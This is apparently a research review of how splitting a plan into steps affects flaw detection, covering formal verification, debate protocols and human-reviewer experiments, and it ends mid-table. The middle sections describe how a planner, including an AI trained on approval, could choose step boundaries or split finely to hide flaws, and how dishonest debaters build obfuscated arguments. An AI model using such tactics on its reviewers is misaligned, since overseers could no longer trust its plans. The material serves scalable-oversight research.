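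The largest test was a program of 210 functions and about 20,000 lines that reads security certificates. Using Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT proved all the conditions needed to rule out run-time errors, such as reading from an invalid memory address, and 90.6% of the conditions in its own contracts. PREGUSS, an earlier system that works upwards from the called functions, proved 58.3% and 59.6% respectively with the same model and took about 12 times as long.

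Lin and colleagues also tested leaving out "Demand" messages. This made almost no difference in four programs with short chains of calls. In two parts of the certificate program with long chains, the share of contract conditions proved fell from 99.7% to 81% with Claude Opus and 84% with Claude Sonnet. They ran this comparison only once per model, but the drop is large and occurs where one would expect many dependencies to span several functions.

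All this correcting considerably reduces the speed gained by working in parallel. On one of those two parts, 32 agents working at once would have been 19 times as fast as a single agent if they had stopped after the first round of guesses, but they were only 7 times as fast once they had reconciled the contracts. On a program with a similar number of functions but shorter chains of calls, the final speed-up was 12 times. VERDICT also makes more calls to the AI model, and it cost about three times as much as PREGUSS on the largest program.

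Lin and colleagues call the size of the pieces an open question. With one agent per function, agents must negotiate every dependency between functions, and the most closely connected functions require the most negotiation. They suggest giving a group of such functions to a single agent, which could settle the dependencies among them without negotiating. However, with larger groups, fewer agents would work at the same time, and each would have more to read.

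In VERDICT, a contract that doesn't fit usually shows up as a failed proof, so mismatches mainly add time and expense. A hospital reviewing a written plan has no verifier, so a mismatch that nobody notices stays in the plan.

### Choosing where to cut

A plan needs fewer contracts if it is split where little passes between steps. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others.

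A cut between two phases of the hospital plan might separate only one pair of dependent actions and still let laboratory results end up in the wrong charts. Counting the dependencies that cross each cut is a reasonable way to choose between cuts if the dependencies are about equally risky, but one dangerous dependency may matter more than ten harmless ones.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this idea precise for AI agents by describing an agent's work as a network of actions. A later action depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier one from the agent's record would make the later one clearly worse. A "bridge edge" is a dependency that is the only connection between two parts of the network. The paper proves that splitting the work at a bridge edge never increases the total amount that the agents have to reread. For example, an agent that rereads all its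 previous actions before each of 60 equally long actions rereads 1,770 in total. Two agents with 30 actions each reread 870, plus at most 30 for the one earlier result that the second agent needs.

This result measures how much there is to read, not how many flaws a reader would miss. It also assumes that the whole course of the work is known in advance. In practice, the agents have to guess where the bridge edges will be. On a set of everyday tasks, Yuan and colleagues' system scored 0.66, where 1 means finding every bridge edge and reporting no false ones. A written plan comes closer to meeting the assumption because it lists all its actions before the review begins, but it doesn't list all their dependencies. The plan here doesn't mention that action 41 relies on the old patient numbers, which is most of what a reviewer would need to discover.

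Experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that the structure of the task matters a lot. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent completed 77% of command-line tasks, while three existing methods for dividing the work among several agents completed between 67% and 71%. On the everyday tasks, two of those three methods clearly beat the single agent. When the researchers examined the runs afterwards, they found fewer bridge edges in the coding tasks.

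On the everyday tasks, their own system scored 62.5 with a maximum of two agents, 69.3 with three, 71.8 with four, 67.3 with five and 64.0 with six. These tasks had 2.82 bridge edges on average, and cutting those edges would divide a task into almost four parts, which is close to the best maximum. This is weaker evidence for plan review than it looks, because the agents were doing the work rather than judging it, and the scores also reflect how well they coordinated.

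Splitting the plan in layers also limits the number of checks. The hospital could divide its 60 actions into 5 phases, each phase into 3 jobs, and each job into 4 actions. If reviewers compared only actions within the same job, jobs within the same phase, and the phases with each other, they would check 90 pairs of actions, 15 pairs of jobs and 10 pairs of phases, for a total of 115 comparisons instead of 1,770.

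The saving depends on the summaries. Actions 7 and 41 are in different phases, so only the reviewer comparing phase 1 with phase 4 could connect them. That reviewer sees a description of each phase, not its 12 actions. If phase 1 is described as "merge the patient lists of the two sites", the description omits the change of numbers, and the reviewer can't check it against phase 4. Lipton's conditions apply here too, because a summary can stand in for a phase only if it includes everything in the phase that can affect other phases.

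The hospital could also collect every action in the plan that uses patient numbers and give them to one reviewer as an extra item. If there are nine such actions, that reviewer reads far less than someone who reviews the whole plan, but still sees both ends of the link. This catches mismatches only in things that someone thought to collect.

### Reviewing the whole plan as well

A more general remedy is to keep the small steps and add a separate review of the whole. *STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that does this for long mathematical proofs. Once the system chooses an approach, a language model divides the proof into sections and records which earlier sections each one may use. The model's instructions warn against "tiny bookkeeping steps". A local reviewer, also a model, checks each finished section against its assigned task and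 the sections it relies on. After every section passes, a global verifier reads the original problem and the complete proof.

The global verifier checks for problems that can remain even when every section seems sound. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, or a symbol may change meaning between sections. The proof may leave out a case, or prove something slightly different from the original claim. A local reviewer may have accepted a result on a condition that later sections leave out. Several models do this review, and the system doesn't settle disagreements by majority vote, because one specific fatal error is enough to reject the proof. If the error is in how two sections fit together, the verifier's report has to name both.

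These are sensible reasons, but the main results don't show how much the global verifier contributes. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system produced acceptable proofs for 54.0% of 300 research-level theorems, compared with 30.3% when the same model answered directly. That gain also comes from trying many approaches in parallel and revising the proof repeatedly. An automated grader with a reported accuracy of just over 90% judged the proofs.

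A whole-plan reviewer, like someone reviewing a very coarse step, has a lot to keep in mind. (One of the proofs that the system drafted is 75 pages long.) But this reviewer can leave local flaws to others and look only for parts that don't fit together. A good review of the whole plan is also a reason to make the other reviewers' steps smaller. In the chain model, a whole-plan reviewer who catches half of the remaining joint flaws has the same effect as halving b, which lowers the best step size for the other reviewers from 3.5 to 2.5 actions.

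Giving that reviewer something specific to look for also helps. Leslie Lamport, who had developed a method similar to Owicki and Gries's, later commented on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that breaking such proofs into separate assertions had been a mistake. He had come to prefer writing a single invariant, a statement about the whole system that every action must keep true.

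For the hospital, an invariant might be "every laboratory result can be traced to the patient it came from". A reviewer would check each of the 60 actions against it, which takes 60 checks instead of 1,770. At action 7, they would have to ask what happens to results stored under the old numbers. But this invariant doesn't cover the dates of birth, and a plan could easily need a dozen invariants, each of which someone has to think of.

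### Would complete interfaces be enough?

Poor paperwork is part of the problem. If the description of every step included everything that other steps rely on, a reviewer could judge each step alone without missing joint flaws. A better-labelled sheet for action 41, for example, would have been enough to expose the mismatch.

But someone has to check that the descriptions are complete, and a reviewer who sees only one step will have trouble doing this. The sheet that listed only "patient number" looked complete. To notice the gap, a reviewer would have needed to know from action 7 that the plan contained two kinds of patient number. AI reviewers have a similar problem when they judge a claim taken out of context.

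Formal verification goes furthest towards solving this, because a proof fails if it needs an assumption that nobody has stated. Even so, in the two parts of the certificate program with long chains of calls, fewer than half of VERDICT's agents had reached a settled contract after one round of work, and the number stopped rising only after about eight rounds. The finished contracts are also complete only for the property that the verifier checks, so a program verified to be free of run-time errors can still attach results to the wrong patients. A plan written in ordinary language has no automatic check that fails when an assumption is missing.

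Complete descriptions also take longer to review as steps shrink. If each connection end in the Rent's rule example needs one line of description, a plan split into steps of 12 actions has 67 such lines to read, or about one per action. The same plan split into single actions has 180, or three per action. If each action also takes one line, three-quarters of what reviewers read in the single-action plan describes other steps, which removes much of the appeal of small steps.

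## What changes when the planner chooses the steps

So far, nobody has placed the boundaries between steps with the flaws in mind. If the planner also splits the plan, the same planner introduces the flaws and chooses the boundaries, so averages over random boundaries no longer apply.

Suppose the hospital plan has a single mismatch, between two neighbouring actions. With steps of four actions, randomly placed boundaries would separate the pair a quarter of the time. A planner who wanted to hide the mismatch could always put a boundary between the two actions.

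This can happen even when the planner is honest. A planner who doesn't realise that the laboratory files still use the old patient numbers will see no reason to have actions 7 and 41 reviewed together, so the misunderstanding that causes the flaw also hides it. An AI planner might learn to hide flaws without aiming to. If its developer trains it on reviewers' approval, training reinforces whatever ways of splitting the plan win approval, and some of those may win it because reviewers miss more flaws.

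The planner can also choose the number of steps. Suppose the reviewer accepts any step that looks at least 99% likely to be sound. This rule allows a 1% risk for each step, whatever its size, so splitting a plan into more steps raises the total risk allowed. If the risks are independent, an accepted plan of n steps can have up to a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of containing a flaw, which is about 5% for 5 steps and 45% for 60. A planner can therefore get a risky plan past the reviewer by splitting it more finely.

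### A flaw that nobody can find

Researchers encountered a harder version of this problem in debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone judges between them. In the recursive form, a debater supports an answer with several subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, and this repeats until the claim is simple enough to judge. The subclaims correspond to the steps of a plan, and the debater defending the answer chooses them.

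*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The questions were physics problems, and the researchers picked judges who reasoned well but got at least one easy physics question wrong. New rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

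The same problem could arise in a hospital. Suppose a trial run copies 100 batches of laboratory results and ends up one result short. The planner still claims that the move loses no results, and supports this with a separate subclaim for each batch that it copies completely. Anyone who has seen the total knows that one subclaim is false, but the total doesn't show which, and checking a batch takes a day. An opponent can only say that each subclaim has a 1% chance of being false. If the judge picks one batch to check, that batch will almost certainly have copied completely.

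In this example the judge could simply look at the total. The physics debates were harder, because an expert's reason for distrusting an argument could be an intuition from solving many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a layperson. The honest arguments didn't look very different either. In two examples from Barnes and Christiano, about 30 claims were already on the page with less than half of the argument written out, and an error in one of many places could have undermined the whole. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim.

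Barnes and Christiano give examples but don't report how often the problem occurs, and they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples do show that the problem can arise in ordinary arguments between people, not only in mathematical constructions.

### One false step in a hundred

A reviewer who knows only how likely each step is to be sound can't work out how likely the whole plan is to be sound. If exactly one of a plan's 100 steps is false and nobody knows which, each step is 99% likely to be sound, but the whole plan has no chance of being sound. Multiplying the probabilities gives 37%, which is wrong because the steps aren't independent. If instead one misunderstanding has a 1% chance of spoiling all 100 steps at once, each step is still 99% likely to be sound, and so is the whole plan.

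Finer splitting doesn't help, as a method from Barnes and Christiano shows. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can then split each assertion the same way with new statements, and exactly one of the resulting claims will always be false.

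| Rounds of splitting | Claims | How likely each claim looks | Chance that ten random checks include the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 93.8% | 63% |
| 7 | 128 | 99.2% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 1% |

Each split in this recipe adds new material. If a planner instead only cuts an existing text into smaller pieces, checking a tenth of the text still finds a single flaw a tenth of the time. Smaller steps then do harm if each one takes extra setup time, or if the reviewer follows something like the 99% rule.

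Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks can support an argument only if it is small, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Suppose a conclusion is correct unless at least 5% of the steps are false. If the conclusion is wrong, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including a false step, even in a plan of 100,000 steps. If one false step in 1,000 is enough to make the conclusion wrong, 60 checks have a 6% chance of including one.

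### Judging only the disputed step

One reply is to let an opponent search for flaws, so that the judge rules on a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this works under certain conditions. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all T steps of an argument, the other picks a step to dispute, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest debater's computation grows roughly as T·log T, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

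In another version, the first debater describes the state the work should be in at the halfway point, and the opponent picks which half to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed half until one step is left, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 steps.

Fine steps would then take little of the judge's time. At the earlier figure of one minute of overhead per step, the judge would spend one minute on overhead instead of the hour that 60 single actions take. The opponent could compare all 1,770 pairs of actions in the hospital plan, and the judge would only need to check the pair the opponent objected to.

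The proof assumes a lot, though. The debater must be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and everyone must know the checking procedure in advance. Both debaters must be able to predict accurately what a person would say about any step. The theorem also assumes that the result is right if every step of the procedure is right, so it doesn't cover flaws in how the steps fit together unless the procedure checks for them. Nor does it cover obfuscated arguments, which contain steps that neither debater can judge. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves that problem open.

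A further theorem allows for variation in human judgements. It requires that if the probability of each judgement shifts slightly, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times as much. The number of human judgements then grows as K², so there is a saving only if K is well below the square root of T. For a fragile argument, K can be about as large as T. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires millions of sampled judgements of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the length of the argument and doesn't give a practical number of judgements.

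### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address arguments that are too long to write out in full. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. In the version revised in July 2026, the debate runs as follows:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states the probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
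2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they go together (for example, that exactly one of them is false).
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the current claim comes out true. On average, the prover gains if the estimator's earlier probability was off in the direction the prover named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
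5. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with, and the debate returns to point 2, with larger rewards each time.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator was.

The estimator can assume, without finding the flaw, that exactly one of the 100 batches' subclaims is false and give each a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates are consistent with a low probability for the planner's conclusion. Whichever batch the prover picks is probably fine, so the estimate for it is off by one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

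The paper proves two results about rewards. First, an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its way of splitting is stable. Second, whatever the prover does, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This result doesn't require stability. If the only available splits are unstable, the protocol therefore errs towards rejecting sound arguments rather than accepting unsound ones. Both results concern average incentives and don't guarantee a correct verdict in each debate.

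A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. Suppose 60 out of 90 studies do. To remove the majority, the answers for 15 of those 60 studies, or a quarter, would have to be wrong. If a random quarter were wrong, each of the 60 answers would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4.

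Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before it gives a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. A plan that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100 when split in a single level, because a single error in a random step always spoils the plan but gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong. Splitting the plan repeatedly into halves lowers ρ to 2 but takes seven levels, so ρ^d is 2⁷ = 128. Challenging subclaims at random needs about q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims per level. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ equals q and the protocol has no advantage over random challenges. If each claim has nine subclaims, six of them true, and needs only a majority to be true, ρ is 3, and three levels take about 27 debates rather than 729.

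The number of subclaims per split also has to be small. The paper's bound on the estimator's computation grows as q·2^(3q) for q subclaims, so the bound for ten subclaims is over 80 million times the bound for two. This bound applies to one construction, and another may need less computation.

A hospital plan doesn't split in a stable way, since one wrong date format is enough to corrupt the dates of birth, but the evidence that the plan works might split stably. Suppose the planner offers a trial run, a comparison of totals and a check of 200 charts by nurses, any two of which would be convincing. If all three hold up, ρ is only 1.5. Stability would then be a reason to review independent pieces of evidence about the plan as well as its actions. This way of splitting the review differs from those discussed so far.

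### Criticism and a first test

According to the revised paper, the main theorem in an earlier version defined stability incorrectly, and three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the earlier version for a wider audience, and Beth Barnes replied that it didn't solve the examples from her 2020 work. She read the condition as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The corrected definition is less strict because it allows such arguments a large ρ, but they still gain nothing over random challenges. Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have found more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence. How often such arguments exist is still an open question.

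In the same discussion, Irving said that the result depends on the two systems having similar knowledge and ability. A stronger prover could steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't counter. He also agreed that systematic human bias can break the method. This is a concern for plan review because a planner that seeks approval would learn those biases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety case would need.

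In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They prove that a single prover can be enough if the result stays the same when a small share ε of the human judges' answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the number of human judgements grows roughly as 1/ε, however long the work is. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations; the difficulty arises when the result depends on every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness by asking several people the same question. That would protect the hospital against one reviewer's slip, but the plan would still fail if it used the wrong date format.

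In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in prover–estimator debate. The questions were about long passages, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. The training largely failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives and the training method rather than scale alone, but with models this small and debates this shallow, they can't rule out scale as the main cause. They also didn't measure obfuscation. The drifting subclaims are still a useful warning that a planner may split a plan badly simply because nothing in its training rewards splitting it well.

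### Who should choose the steps

None of these proofs shows that the reviewer has to choose the steps. In prover–estimator debate, the prover chooses both the subclaims and which one to examine. The protocol is protected because the estimator can give a whole argument a low probability without naming the false part. If the hospital lets its planner split the plan, its reviewer probably also needs to be able to reject the plan without pointing to a faulty step. Some sound plans would then fail review until the planner found better evidence for them.

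Letting the reviewer choose the steps is an unproven proposal, but it would stop the planner from setting the boundaries. Barnes distinguishes splits where the debaters could quickly tell which part contains a flaw from splits where they couldn't. A reviewer might get more of the first kind by dividing the plan according to their own expertise. But they would have to understand the plan fairly well before they could split it, and they may not know that actions 7 and 41 are related, just as the planner didn't. A third party has less reason to seek approval, though the studies of correlated errors suggest that a second AI system may share the planner's blind spots.

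Using two different splits requires less of any one person. Suppose the hospital uses steps of four actions and picks each split's starting point at random after the planner has finished, so the planner can't plan around the boundaries. Two independent splits would both separate a given pair of neighbouring actions only one time in 16. Actions 7 and 41 are too far apart for this to help, so they would still need the extra item that collects everything about patient numbers.

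Splitting the same claims again would not expose the missing laboratory result, because regrouping the 100 batches would still leave one false claim that nobody can locate. The reviewer would need evidence that doesn't depend on finding the batch that contains it, such as the total, and permission to reject the plan on that evidence.

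## Experiments with human reviewers

In the simple model, the best step size depends on how much more often people miss flaws as steps get longer, and on how often a boundary between steps hides a mismatch. Experiments with people could measure both, but most existing ones measured something else, such as how long people took, which format they preferred, or how well they did a task themselves.

### One code change or two

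The closest experiment comes from software development, where a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request" and a colleague reads it before accepting it. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, asked 28 people to review the same code, either as one pull request or as two. Twelve were professional developers and the rest were graduate students. The change covered about 100 lines in seven files of an arcade game, which had about 3,000 lines in total. It both gave one of the enemies new behaviour and moved some code that all the enemies used into one place. The researchers had planted three bugs in the change. Before the review, everyone added three small features to the game to get to know it.

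| Outcome | One pull request (14 reviewers) | Two pull requests (14 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False reports of bugs | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds |

Only the difference in false reports was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The groups did equally well on questions about what the change was for.

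The miss rate was therefore 52% for the whole change and 60% for the split one. With 14 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Based on the spread of the scores, a rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting runs from 0.8 fewer bugs found per reviewer to 0.4 more. If the miss rate were proportional to length, as in the simple model, halving the change would have halved the misses, and each reviewer would have found about 0.8 more bugs, which is outside the interval. But 100 lines may be too short for length to matter much, and reviewers may have missed many of the bugs because they didn't understand the game well enough, which smaller pieces wouldn't fix.

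The fall in false reports is more surprising, because if each pull request had the same chance of receiving one, two should have produced more than one did. In the screen recordings, people with two pull requests more often opened related files to see how the code fitted in, which may explain the fall. One reviewer of the combined change complained that only one class (a section of the program) used a certain method. Other classes used it too, which the reviewer would have seen by opening them.

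The evidence for this effect is thin, though. It comes from seven false reports in total, and di Biase and colleagues chose not to adjust for testing several outcomes. The usual correction for the three outcomes in that comparison (bugs, false reports and suggestions) would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.09.

The experiment provides even less evidence about joint flaws. The researchers separated two different jobs, which is a natural place to split, and the same reviewer read both halves and could look up the rest of the program. Their advice to submit unrelated changes separately is reasonable, since they found no clear harm from it, but they didn't test cutting one job into smaller pieces.

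They also cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim, in which students did review tasks better, in about the same time, when the changes were separated. Another study, by Baum and colleagues, found that people review small changes better than large ones. This is weaker evidence for splitting than it sounds, because a change that is small to begin with has fewer connections to lose than a large change cut into pieces.

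### Judging a step without seeing the rest

Reviewers who see every piece can still connect them. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tried a stricter arrangement where each judge saw only one step of an argument.

The arguments were about film reviews. An expert, who worked for Ought, read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to rebut it. Ought tested three versions of each argument:

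- In the bare version, judges saw only the claim.
- In the one-step version, they saw the claim with short quotes for and against it.
- In the several-step version, the expert first broke the claim into subclaims. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes. Others saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true.

The last version had 4.2 steps on average, and an argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, with at least four people judging each step in the main analysis. Ought doesn't say how many people took part in this experiment, but it mentions more than 60 participants across its experiments in a general update.

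The combined judgements were right for 28 of 51 claims in the bare version, 33 of 51 in the one-step version and 34 of 49 in the several-step version. Ought acknowledges that the last two results are too close to tell apart. In the several-step version, judges let through only 1 of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. A hospital that reviewed plans this way would rarely approve a bad plan, but it would send back more than half of its good ones.

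Even these figures are too favourable, because Ought chose the best rule for combining people's estimates in each version after seeing the data. It needed a rule because people disagreed widely about the same step. For the several-step version, the rule was roughly to reject an argument if any judge rated any step below 23%. Three other rules, applied to the same judgements, gave accuracies between 55% and 67%.

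Ought also examined nine false claims that passed under a less strict rule. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic view of history. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics were the reason. Each subclaim looked relevant, and the gap was easy to miss. The person writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

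Another failure came from lost context. The claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was spread over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal quote could contain only 200. Like the sheet for action 41 in the hospital plan, the judge's sheet was accurate but left out something that would have changed the verdict.

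Steps that were too complicated also contributed to eight of the nine failures. Ought suggested breaking them down further but hadn't tested this. Smaller steps might well have helped with subtle wording, but they seem less likely to have helped with the "kids" and "brats", since a judge who saw even less of the argument would have known no more about the characters' ages.

The three versions don't show the effect of step size alone, because the several-step version also added new subclaims and gave some judges more text to read. The most important missing comparison is a group of judges who read the whole argument at once. The results show that people can learn something from isolated steps, but without that group they don't show whether isolating the steps made people better or worse at judging.

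### When small pieces help people work accurately

*Break It Down*, a 2015 paper by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison of large and small pieces, although its participants did the work instead of reviewing it. Each of 110 online workers did one of three kinds of task: adding up a ten-item receipt, sorting seven lines of numbers, or typing out about 30 seconds of speech. Everyone did their task both whole and in pieces, with and without interruptions. In the split version of the receipt task, workers saw one item at a time and added it to a running total. Sorting became a series of choices between two lines, and the speech was split into five parts at natural pauses.

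People made fewer errors with the small pieces in all three tasks. For the receipts, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the chance of a wrong total was about 10% for the whole task and 5% for the split one. The estimate for receipts alone is imprecise, but the effect across the three tasks was clear (p < 0.001). Small pieces took longer for adding and sorting, partly because workers had to type many more numbers. When the researchers asked about difficulty, 77% of participants on average preferred the small pieces.

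The researchers also interrupted people with eight short sums in some trials. This slowed down people adding a whole receipt, while those working in small pieces took about as long as before. Across all three tasks, the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.10), and interruptions didn't noticeably affect accuracy in either format. Small steps might therefore save some time for a hospital reviewer whose phone keeps ringing, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that coping better with interruptions would also lead to fewer missed flaws.

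These tasks suit small pieces unusually well because the running total is all a person needs from earlier pieces to do the next addition. Cheng and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved because people wrote down results they would otherwise have had to remember. A plan reviewer could similarly keep a running list of what the plan has changed so far. But somebody has to know what belongs on that list, whereas people doing the receipt task only have to keep track of one number.

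The transcription task also suggests that people split long tasks for themselves. Workers given the whole recording started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times, and splitting it for them didn't make the task take significantly longer. Someone reviewing 12 actions as one step might likewise read them in groups of three or four. If so, the step sizes reviewers actually use would differ less than the assigned ones, and an experiment that records only the assigned sizes would miss this. Cheng and colleagues also expect small pieces to help less when a task already fits in memory, such as sorting three lines, and note that many complex tasks have no obvious places to split them.

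### When to check an agent at work

Someone supervising an AI agent must similarly choose how much work to let it do between checks. The checkpoint model by Zhou and colleagues follows the cycle they had observed in users: confirm, diagnose, correct and redo.

Suppose the user has approved everything up to action 10, and the next check comes after action 14. They compare the current state with what the agent was supposed to do (confirm). If something is wrong, they return to action 11 and look at one action at a time until they find the first mistake (diagnose). If the mistake is in action 12, they tell the agent how to fix it (correct), and the agent repeats actions 12, 13 and 14 (redo). An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time gets all four right about 66% of the time, so roughly one check in three would lead to this extra work.

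To place the checks, the model needs the expected time for each possible choice. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time from the moment the user has approved action i to the end of the task. If the next check comes after action j, the expected time is

time to confirm at j
+ P(actions i+1 to j are all correct) × V(j)
+ the sum, over each possible first mistake m, of P(m is the first mistake) × [time to diagnose actions i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo actions m to j + V(m−1)].

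The last term is V(m−1) because the user knows that everything before the mistake is correct, but the agent may make a new mistake when it repeats the rest. V(i) is the smallest of these times over all possible values of j. A program can start from the last action, where a check is required, and work backwards to find the best next check from each position. Checks are closer together if the agent makes more mistakes or takes longer to redo its work, and further apart if each check takes the user longer.

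Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents filling an online shopping cart, editing images, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Each task had 8 to 16 actions. Participants supervised each task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end, and the agent made a mistake at the same position both times. A seventh trial had no mistake, so that people wouldn't expect one every time.

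Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Most of the benefit came from early mistakes, where the time fell by about 29%. For mistakes in the middle it fell by about 2%, and for late mistakes it rose by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had taken time without finding anything. The saving also varied by task, ranging from about 7% for image editing to 17% for shopping.

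Each check was 38% quicker with the intermediate schedule because people only had to consider the agent's latest actions. This fits the intuition that small pieces are easier to judge, although quicker checks aren't necessarily more accurate. The agent's own work took up 78% of the total time, and reviewing a written plan involves no equivalent step.

In the survey afterwards, 81% of participants preferred intermediate checks, and the same share agreed that the checks reduced errors. But this second result is their impression, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how many mistakes participants missed. Participants also said they would check less often on tasks that seemed easy. Shopping seemed easy to many of them, but the simulated agent made more mistakes per action there than in the other two tasks.

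No group in this experiment checked every action. In the earlier study with eight users, people tried this on one task, and one said they would rather do the job themselves than check everything the agent did. That is a good reason to avoid checking every action when time is short, but it doesn't show whether doing so would have caught more mistakes than the intermediate schedule.

The model can't show this either, because it assumes that the user notices every mistake. If that were true, every schedule would end with a correct result, and schedules would differ only in how long they took. The model also assumes that one mistake makes every later state wrong, so the next check will reveal it. In the hospital plan, nothing looks wrong after action 7, and someone who checked the new patient numbers after action 12 would approve them. The problem only appears at action 41, and by then the first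 12 actions would count as proven correct under the model.

### Whether checks should come early

Because catching early mistakes is beneficial, evenly spaced checks may not be the best choice. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) argue that when a person has a fixed number of checks, each gap between them should be at least as long as the one before. They call this the nonuniformity principle.

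In their model, an agent produces a document or other product in T stages without fully knowing what the person wants, and the person reviews the work K times. They assume that the agent's expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review, regardless of which part of the work it is doing. Each review reduces the error in everything before it to a fixed fraction. They also assume that each review takes more effort than the one before, because the person reads the whole product so far.

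A small example shows why the principle follows. Suppose the first two reviews come after stages 5 and 7, leaving gaps of 5 and 2. Moving the first review to stage 2 changes the gaps to 2 and 5. The total expected error stays the same because only the order of the gaps has changed, but the first review now covers two stages of work instead of five, so the person has less to read. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes directly before a shorter one. The principle doesn't apply to whatever the agent produces after the last review. If reading gets burdensome quickly enough, the best schedule puts all K reviews at the beginning.

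For a finished plan, the important assumption is that the reviewer starts again from action 1 at every check. If the reviewer of the hospital plan instead reads each step only once, total reading is the same wherever the boundaries are, and the reason for growing gaps disappears. Luo and Ding show that without reviewing costs, the reviewed gaps should differ by at most one stage. Once the position of the last review is fixed, the same holds if the cost of reading depends only on the new material. Early checks also help while work is in progress, because feedback can change what the agent does next. A hospital could use this if its planner wrote the plan one phase at a time and waited for comments, but not if all 60 actions were already on paper.

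Luo and Ding compared six schedules in two experiments. Both experiments had ten stages, and all but one of the schedules had three reviews. In the first experiment, an agent wrote the section on earlier research for each of 40 scientific papers. In the second, an agent built ten web pages. A language model, rather than a person, played the human reviewer, with access to the real section or a document describing the intended page. The same model then graded the results from 1 to 10. This model was DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the writing experiment and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the web page experiment.

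| Reviews after stages | Gaps | Text read (tokens), writing | Quality, writing | Quality, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 511 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
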